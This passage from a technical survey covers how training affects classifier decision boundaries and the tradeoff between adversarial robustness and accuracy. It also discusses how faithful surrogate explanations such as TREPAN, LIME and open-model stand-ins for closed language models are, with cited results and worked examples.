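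The objection no longer applies if the fine-tuned copy replaces the original. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes this approach with RoBERTa, a language model trained to predict masked words. Fine-tuning it with masked inputs produced a classifier whose own explanations can be tested by masking, with no loss of performance on any of 16 datasets. Among the networks that Zheng and colleagues tested, using the copy would lower clean accuracy by 0.13 points for the CIFAR-100 ResNet and 3.34 points for the ViT, and raise it by 4.17 points for the convolutional network for Boiler.

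## How training can change local behaviour and class separation separately

A network can be trained on inputs altered by random masking, random noise or adversarial perturbations, among other methods. Noise and adversarial perturbations are older methods than masking, and both can change how a network behaves near its inputs far more than they change its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Even training on unaltered inputs can improve class separation while bringing the boundary closer to the data.

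### Ordinary training moves the boundary closer

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the distance from images to the decision boundary as they trained small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. After each pass through the data, they used DeepFool to estimate this distance for 1,000 randomly chosen images.

For a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the average distance to the decision boundary rose sharply after the first pass through the training data, then trended downwards over the remaining 39. Test error was falling during much of that time, so ordinary overfitting probably doesn't explain the decline. Mickisch and colleagues also doubt that the network was too small to keep the boundary farther away, because the same architecture did so under adversarial training.

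They suggest that training moves the boundary towards misclassified images because cross-entropy penalises wrong labels. Once the boundary passes such an image, the image is classified correctly but is still very close to the boundary. This can't be the whole explanation, because distances to the boundary also shrank among correctly classified images in general.

DeepFool gives only upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary, and the networks were small. The paper lists CIFAR-10 among its datasets but shows no results for it, so the finding is best established for simple images.

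### Why noise smooths a network

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding a little noise to the inputs has the same effect as penalising steep outputs. Suppose a network has one output y(x), the target is t, and training minimises the average of ½(y(x) − t)². Each time the network sees an input, the trainer adds a new random vector ξ. Its elements have a mean of zero and a variance of η², and they are uncorrelated. For small noise, a Taylor expansion gives

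y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + Σ ξᵢ ∂y/∂xᵢ + ½ Σ ξᵢξⱼ ∂²y/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

The next step is to put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ vanish because the noise has zero mean. The product ξᵢξⱼ averages to η² if i = j and to zero otherwise. The average error is then approximately

½(y − t)² + (η²/2) Σ [(∂y/∂xᵢ)² + (y − t) ∂²y/∂xᵢ²].

(Bishop prints the last term with an extra factor of ½, which doesn't affect the result.) The last term becomes negligible at the minimum. Under squared error, the best output for an input is the average of its possible targets, so y − t averages to almost zero there. Training with noise is therefore equivalent to training without it and adding the penalty

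(η²/2) Σ (∂y/∂xᵢ)²,

averaged over the data. With a noise level of η = 0.1, a gradient of length 3 adds 0.045 to the error, while a gradient of length 1 adds only 0.005. The network therefore learns outputs that change slowly around the data.

The theorem assumes that the noise is small and has zero mean, that there is plenty of data, and that the network is flexible enough to reach the average target. Random masking doesn't meet the assumptions about noise, because blacking out a pixel is a large change and can only darken the image. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that fine-tuning on random masks smooths the boundary.

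Bishop also derives a version for cross-entropy, where y is now a probability and the penalty divides each squared slope of y by y(1 − y). This equals the squared slope of the logit multiplied by y(1 − y). That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so the penalty mostly affects inputs the network is unsure about.

A score can become smoother without moving the boundary. In the two-cloud example, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the inputs widens both clouds equally. The best boundary is still x₁ = 0, but the score that minimizes squared error changes from tanh(2r) to tanh(1.6r). Every point keeps its label and its distance from the boundary, but its logit margin shrinks.

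Training with noise can also remove irregularities in the boundary if noisy copies of training inputs land in them. Random noise rarely lands in a thin spike, but adversarial training searches for such spikes directly.

### Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss,

min over θ of the average of max L(f(x + δ), y),

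where the maximum covers all perturbations δ up to a chosen size. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so an attack approximates it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use typical settings for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each colour value. The basic procedure is:

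1. Take a batch of training images and add a random perturbation within the limit to each.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each colour value, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, using their original labels.
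6. Go on to the next batch and run the attack again, because the network has changed.

The attack makes each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

A common variant, TRADES, changes step 5. It comes from Zhang and colleagues, who split robust error into clean error and boundary error. The first term of the TRADES loss trains class separation, using the true label only for the unaltered image. The second term, weighted by β, trains local behaviour by penalising how much the attack changes the network's output.

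A training method's effect on clean accuracy depends on the dataset. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared several training methods under the ℓ∞ norm, including LLR, which penalises a network whose loss is far from linear around each training image. The datasets included Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet classes.

| Dataset and perturbation size | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
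|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 99.51% | 86.01% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | TRADES, β = 6 | 99.59% | 98.73% |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | Standard | 93.47% | 7.89% |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | LLR | 93.44% | 52.62% |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | Adversarial | 90.33% | 82.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Standard | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | Adversarial | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% |

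LLR on Restricted ImageNet is the clearest case of local behaviour changing by itself. Robust accuracy rose by almost 45 points, while clean accuracy changed by 0.03. These robust accuracies come from a ten-step attack, so a stronger attack could lower them. On CIFAR-10, the gain in robustness came with a drop of about ten points in clean accuracy.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification task in which a classifier cannot become robust without losing accuracy. Each input has a label of +1 or −1. Its first feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Its many other features are weak, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of η times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

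Suppose there are 900 weak features and η is 0.1. One of them alone barely helps predict the label, but their average has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.2 can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, which reduces the accuracy of a classifier that uses their average to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.2 can't change the sign of that feature.

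No classifier can avoid this conflict between clean accuracy and robustness. An input whose first feature is +1 and whose weak features point to −1 could be an unaltered input with the label −1 and a misleading first feature, or an input with the label +1 whose weak features an adversary has shifted. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, and high clean accuracy requires it to output −1, so the attack succeeds in the second case.

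Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the first feature matches the label with probability p, a classifier with a clean error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most e × p/(1 − p). This limit doesn't depend on the amount of training data. For p = 0.95, it is 19e, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%.

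Yang and colleagues reply that real image datasets aren't like this. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label.

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Usual perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
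| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. All the distances are more than twice the usual perturbation size, so perturbations of that size can't turn two images from different classes into the same image.

If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to any perturbation smaller than r. It can do this by assigning each input to the class with the closest possible member, because such a perturbation leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. The task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed has no such gap, because its Gaussian distributions overlap.

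This proves that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training can find it. The classifier in the proof requires access to every possible member of every class. Given only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is much less accurate than a neural network on CIFAR-10.

The experiments by Yang and colleagues also trace the problem to learning. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean accuracy and 93.5% robust accuracy on its training images, but only 83.5% and 43.5% on test images. High clean accuracy and high robust accuracy were therefore compatible on the training images, but the network didn't generalise well to new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise.

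Dropout, which often improves generalisation, reduced the loss of clean accuracy from robust training. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. A standard network with dropout still had higher clean accuracy, at 96.7%.

One of Tsipras and colleagues' experiments suggests that a shortage of data doesn't fully explain why adversarial training can lower clean accuracy. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but the benefit shrank and eventually became a loss as the number of images grew. However, robust training may need far more data than ordinary training, so even the full datasets may be too small.

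### When a robust boundary has to be more complicated

Well-separated classes can still need a complicated boundary. Suppose an input at (0, 0) belongs to one class and inputs at (1, 3) and (1, −3) belong to another. Both are 3.16 away from (0, 0), so discs of radius 1.5 around the three points don't overlap. But the disc around (0, 0) crosses the line between the other two points, which is 1 away from (0, 0). No straight boundary can keep the whole disc on one side and both of those points on the other, so the boundary has to bend.

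Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones apply this idea to image datasets in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*. For each image, they take the *d* nearest images of another class, where *d* is the number of input dimensions, and find the weighted blend of them that is closest to the original image. R* is the smallest distance from any image to its closest blend. At perturbation sizes of R* or more, a robust boundary must have more bends than an accurate one, provided the blend still belongs to the original image's class.

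For CIFAR-10, half the smallest ℓ₂ distance between images of different classes is 1.375, but R* is 0.578. The usual ℓ₂ perturbation size in tests, 0.5, is just below R*. The usual ℓ∞ size, 8/255, can exceed R* in ℓ₂ distance if at least 340 of the 3,072 colour values change by that amount. For MNIST, R* is larger than half the distance between classes, so this calculation is no reason to expect a more complicated boundary.

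Most of the critical CIFAR-10 blends are blurred pictures without a recognisable object, so robust training that reaches them teaches the network to give definite labels to images that don't clearly belong to any class. When Kienitz and colleagues added such blends to the training data with the original image's label, accuracy under Gaussian noise rose from 52.1% to 60.0%, but clean test accuracy fell.

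Kienitz and colleagues also compared robust networks with standard versions of the same architectures. In the four pairs they report in detail, the robust networks gave 79% to 94% of the critical blends the original image's label, compared with 50% to 62% for the standard ones. They conclude that robust networks learn more complicated boundaries. Their evidence is indirect because they didn't count the bends. Their conclusion is compatible with the finding that adversarial training flattens the boundary near images, since a boundary can curve more gently and still go around more images.

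A more complicated boundary usually takes more data to learn. This would explain why networks trained on 50,000 images fail to be both robust and accurate even when the classes are far enough apart for such a classifier to exist.

### Current accuracy figures

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from the public RobustBench leaderboard with standard models. The table shows the most robust model in each category as of July 2026, with its robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

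| Dataset, norm and perturbation size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four models date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard, so the records had stood for about two years.

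The last column overstates the loss from robustness because the best standard models often have different architectures from the robust ones. Robust models scored 4.0 to 14.0 points lower on average than standard models of exactly the same architecture, depending on the category. Only two robust models beat their standard baselines, both by 0.4 points or less, and one of those baselines had a related architecture rather than the same one.

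These figures support Yang and colleagues on one point. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 83.5% and a robust accuracy of 43.5% in 2020. The current leader scores far higher on both, even under a stronger attack, so robustness did not require most of the accuracy lost in 2020. Part of the improvement came from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, reached 74% robust accuracy by training on 300 million synthetic images.

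Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, however much computation developers use. Getting close to that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They estimate that people would also score about 90% on the same test, because some of the attacked images no longer match their labels.

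### Labels that stay the same when they should change

A network can also be too stable. If a small change turns an image of one class into an image of another, the network should change its label. When it doesn't, the changed image is called an invariance-based adversarial example.

Suppose the inputs lie on a line, the true classes meet at 0, and the nearest training examples on either side of 0 are at −3 and 1. The boundary that is as far as possible from both examples is at their midpoint, −1. If the example at 1 is moved by less than 2, a network with this boundary still gives it the same label, although its true class changes once it has moved 1 to the left. The network mislabels every input between −1 and 0.

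This mistake would help the network pass a robustness test. With a perturbation size of 1.5, the test requires every altered version of the example at 1 to keep its original label. The network with its boundary at −1 passes, but a classifier with its boundary at 0, where the true classes meet, fails.

Similarly, on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from a small human study that about 10% of images attacked within the usual limit of 8/255 no longer fit their original labels. In one case, people no longer recognised a horse as a horse. The attack targeted a robust network, and earlier research found that attacks on robust networks are more likely to fool people as well.

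This result also limits what we can conclude from the class distances Yang and colleagues measured. The closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are about seven times the usual perturbation size apart, but a perturbation of the usual size can sometimes change what people see. The correct label can therefore change over a much smaller distance than the one separating photographs in the dataset. A classifier that was perfectly robust by the usual definition would mislabel some of the images between those photographs.

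Robust networks also accept many inputs that no person would. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in only about 10 to 20. Across 18 networks, the images tended to vary in fewer dimensions when the network was more robust, but even for the most robust networks they varied in far more dimensions than photographs did. The method may exaggerate this gap, because it starts from random noise and alters it only until the network is confident, so the images can keep most of the noise.

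Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared robust networks with people. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two classifiers' labels, with ten people judging each picture.

On pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be about 50%, because whenever two classifiers disagree over two labels, exactly one matches the person. The more informative test used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to create the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time,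 while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues chose the pictures to provoke disagreement, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

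## Explanations that copy a classifier globally or near one input

A surrogate explanation describes a classifier through a simpler model, such as a small decision tree or a linear model, fitted to the classifier's outputs. The user then reads the tree's rules or the linear model's weights. A global surrogate approximates the classifier over the whole dataset, while a local surrogate approximates it only near one input.

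Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, describe a local explanation as a region around the input and a simple classifier meant to match the original there. The explanation's loss is the share of the data in that region that the two classifiers label differently. If the region contains only the input, a classifier that always outputs that input's label has zero loss, but the user learns nothing new from it. The simple classifier has to match the original on every input if the region is the whole input space.

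### Surrogates fitted to all the data

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, which builds a decision tree to imitate a neural network. Ordinary tree-building programs have fewer training examples left for each split as they move down the tree. TREPAN generates extra inputs that reach the split and labels them with the network, so it can consider at least 1,000 examples for each split. In the experiments, it stopped at 15 splits to keep the trees readable.

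Fidelity is how closely a surrogate matches the classifier's outputs. Craven and Shavlik measured it by how often the tree and the network made the same prediction on test inputs.

| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained on the data (C4.5) | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
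| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees that imitate networks were more accurate than the trees trained directly on the data, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant.

The heart-disease tree's accuracy can differ from its network's by at most 5.9 points, by the earlier bound on disagreement. But a network's advantage over a simple model may be smaller than that. If a network is 93% accurate and a simple model trained directly on the data is 90% accurate, a surrogate with 95% fidelity to the network could be only 88% accurate.

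Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a gap of this kind in regression, where models predict numbers and there are no decision regions. The study measures fidelity with R², the share of the variance in the network's outputs that a linear surrogate reproduces. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the data had 0.78, and the surrogate had 0.67.

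Eshbaugh's explanation is that the network's advantage comes from behaviour that a linear model can't copy. This can't be the whole explanation, because losing that behaviour should leave a model about as good as the ordinary linear one. With plenty of data, a linear model fitted to the network and one fitted to the true costs would be identical unless the network's errors rose or fell with the inputs. The surrogate probably copied some such errors.

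A second experiment used California house prices, with the network trained only on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 both in that range and among the 10% of homes with the highest incomes. The surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range but better at the top, where the network's predictions were poor. Fidelity therefore does not measure whether the copied model is right.

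A global surrogate can show a user which broad rules reproduce most of a classifier's labels, but its fidelity on unaltered inputs does not indicate how far any of those inputs is from the classifier's boundary.

### How LIME fits a surrogate near one input

The best-known local method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for any type of classifier. To explain why a network labels a photograph as a cat, LIME first divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then takes four steps:

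1. **Sample.** Grey out a random selection of patches to make an altered copy, and repeat this to get, for example, 5,000 copies.
2. **Query.** Run the network on every copy and record the probability of "cat".
3. **Weight.** Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of 0.02.
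4. **Fit.** Find a linear model with a small weighted squared error that uses no more than a chosen number of patches.

A patch's weight in the linear model estimates how much its presence raises the probability of "cat". For text, LIME removes words instead of patches. The network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs can affect the result, as in deletion tests of explanations.

LIME can reveal faults that don't show up in test accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94% accurate on held-out posts, but a LIME explanation gave high weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

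"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes cases where LIME can't work. Selecting patches of the image can't explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture. LIME's linear model also copies the classifier poorly if the classifier's output is strongly curved even close to the input.

### How the sampling width decides which boundary is copied

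Suppose a classifier has two input elements, x₁ and x₂, and the score x₂ − 0.5 sin(4x₁), which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Its boundary is a wave along the horizontal axis. It has slope 2 at the origin but is level on average. We want to explain the label of the point (0, 0.2), just above the wave.

We draw samples from an isotropic Gaussian centred on this point, with standard deviation σ, and fit a linear model to the scores by least squares. Sampling close to the input has the same purpose as LIME's weights. With many samples, the linear model's boundary is a line through the origin with slope 2e^(−8σ²). The last two columns of the table give the linear model's R² on new samples from a narrow Gaussian and from a wide one.

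| Sampling width σ | Slope of the copied boundary | R² on samples of width 0.1 | R² on samples of width 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 1.00 | −2.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.89 |

The narrow surrogate copies the steep stretch of boundary beside the input and gives x₁ almost twice the weight of x₂. The wide surrogate copies the overall division between the classes and gives x₁ almost no weight, although the shortest way to change this input's label is mostly a move along x₁.

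In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (2018), Laugel, Renard and colleagues found the same problem in LIME itself. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on two interlocking crescents of points. LIME's version for tables of numbers samples from the whole range of the data and relies on the weights to keep the fit local. With the default width for those weights, the lines it fitted for three points in different places had similar slopes, even though the boundaries nearest those points ran in different directions.

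Laugel and colleagues scored how well the surrogate agreed with the classifier within a small distance of each input, where 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the kernel width raised the average score from 0.89 to 0.96 on the crescents, but only from 0.67 to 0.70 on a credit dataset. They then found the closest point with a different label and drew the samples around that point instead of around the input, which raised the average score on the credit dataset to 0.85. Samples drawn there include both classes, so the surrogate has a boundary to copy.

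A very small kernel width can leave the surrogate with nothing to fit. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained a random forest's prediction about a wine using a width of 0.1, and every feature got a weight of zero because almost all the sample weight fell on the wine itself. They propose drawing the samples close to the input instead, so that the surrogate's feature weights approach the gradient of the classifier's output as the width shrinks. A random forest's output changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the explanation can still be too local to be useful.

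*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that a feature's weight can change sign at widths between these extremes, so the same feature can count for the prediction at one width and against it at another.

### Fidelity near the input and fidelity on average

In the wave example, the wide surrogate has an R² of 0.89 or 0.23, depending on where we test it. A fidelity score, like an agreement score, depends on the distribution used for evaluation. Many studies test the surrogate on samples like those used to fit it. For example, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports an R² of 0.886 for linear surrogates and 0.920 for tree-based ones on a diabetes dataset, both measured on perturbed samples from the neighbourhood. Such scores can be high even when the surrogate fits poorly close to the input.

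Burger measured this effect in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (November 2026). Burger trained a network with two hidden layers on 2,000 points arranged in two noisy crescents, then chose 50 locations where the network's probability for one class was between 0.49 and 0.51. For each location, Burger drew 3,000 Gaussian samples with a standard deviation of 1, fitted a logistic regression to the network's labels, and tested it on 4,500 new samples.

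The study measures disagreement D as the average squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's. Target-model skill compares this with the disagreement of a reference predictor:

skill = 1 − D(surrogate)/D(reference).

The reference here always gives the network's average probability over the fitting samples, so skill is nearly the same as R².

| Distance from the explained point | Share of test samples | Disagreement | Skill |
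|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogates fitted worst near the points they were meant to explain, where disagreement was twice the average. At the points themselves, their probabilities were wrong by 0.19 on average. The overall score barely reflects this because only 4.3% of the samples fall within 0.3 of the explained point. Fitting the surrogates to the network's probabilities instead of its labels made almost no difference.

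The experiment makes a poor local fit likely because all 50 points are on a curved boundary, the samples are spread widely compared with the crescents, and the logistic regression doesn't use LIME's weights. It therefore shows that an average can hide a poor local fit, but not how often this happens with LIME. The problem with the average would be much worse with more dimensions. If the inputs had ten dimensions instead of two, fewer than two Gaussian samples in a billion would fall within 0.3 of the point.

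More flexible surrogates can fit a curved boundary better. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses non-linear surrogates and samples from a ball around the input, and reports lower error than LIME on all its datasets.

Equally faithful surrogates can give different explanations. Burger also explained 250 predictions of a random forest trained on census records, changing only how the samples combined feature values. The surrogates' average disagreement with the forest stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. But shuffling all the features independently changed the top-ranked feature in 20.4% of cases, while simply redrawing the samples changed it in 8.0%.

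### What a user can conclude from a local explanation

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation of a classifier's prediction informative if it rules out some behaviour on a finite sample of inputs that the prediction alone would allow. They prove that even the exact gradient at the input is uninformative if the classifier's score could be any differentiable function, because changing the function in a tiny area around the input can give it any gradient there without affecting its output on the sample. The spikes in the two-cloud example work in much the same way.

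The gradient becomes informative if the user also knows a limit on how fast the gradient can change, because the two together constrain the function over a whole neighbourhood. A limit on the gradient's size is not enough. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several other types of explanation, including the closest input with a different label. If that input is exactly the closest, every input nearer to the original must share the original's label, but an arbitrary input with a different label guarantees nothing about the points between it and the original.

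These theorems cover the worst case, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. A user can test a local surrogate by running the classifier on new inputs near the one being explained, but a loan applicant who sees only decisions and explanations can't do this. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that checking explanations from such limited information requires enough data points to fall inside the same local regions. In high dimensions these regions are often so small that checking would take an impractical number of queries.

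Combining local surrogates can give a global explanation of a model. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) generates hundreds of local surrogates and selects a few that together fit as many inputs as possible within a chosen error. For many problems, five were enough to imitate the model closely. The method counts an input as covered if any selected surrogate fits it, but identifying that surrogate requires the original model's output.

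A local surrogate can suggest which features would move an input towards or away from the boundary, within a stated distance of that input, but not whether the same features matter elsewhere. Its weights are only as reliable as how well it fits the classifier within that distance.

### Open language models as surrogates for closed ones

Researchers who can't inspect a closed language model often study an open one as a surrogate, even though it isn't a copy, and assume that the findings apply to the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity*, published in June 2026, tests this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

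The main test uses 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage. For each question, the researchers recorded the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. They then removed one sentence at a time and used the change in log-odds as that sentence's attribution. Both measurements need only the probabilities that some companies provide with their models' answers. For the open models, the study also compared internal signals, including attention, which controls how much each part of the text influences the processing of other parts.

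The table gives the median squared correlation between pairs of models, where 1 means that one model's values predict the other's perfectly.

| What the study compared | Models | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | All | 0.718 |
| Attributions of sentences | All | 0.451 |
| Attributions of single words | All | 0.168 |
| Average attention | Open | 0.904 |
| Size of the internal change after removing a sentence | Open | 0.843 |
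| How closely that change aligns with the direction separating the two answers | Open | 0.201 |

Models that give similar answers can therefore respond quite differently when the same sentence is removed. In the terms used for other classifiers, their class separation is more similar than their local behaviour.

However, the gap between predictions and attributions depends on which questions the comparison includes. Two models that usually answer correctly will both give high log-odds to questions with one correct answer and low log-odds to questions with the other, which raises the correlation even if their confidence within each group is unrelated. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", the median correlation was 0.498 for log-odds and 0.428 for attributions. When the researchers kept only those that both models answered correctly, the median fell to 0.214 for log-odds and rose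 to 0.559 for attributions. This selection lowers the log-odds correlation partly by narrowing the range of log-odds, but it shows that part of the original gap comes from the models agreeing on the answer.

Attention was similar across models but barely predicted attributions. One open model's average attention had a median squared correlation of 0.001 with a closed model's attributions. The best internal signal, alignment with the direction separating the two answers, reached only 0.267.

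An open model can still help with individual questions. One case study used Qwen 2.5-14B as a substitute for GPT-4o to identify the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the one-third of questions where a single segment most strongly supported the answer, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing the sentence with the most words in common. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Selecting questions on which Qwen was confident did not improve its success rate.

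The study excludes the GPT-5 and Claude families because they don't provide the necessary probabilities, and it covers only questions with a fixed list of answers. For a closed model that does provide probabilities, a user can remove sentences and measure the attributions directly. In that case, the main reason to use an open surrogate is to learn about internal mechanisms, which the study couldn't check in any closed model.
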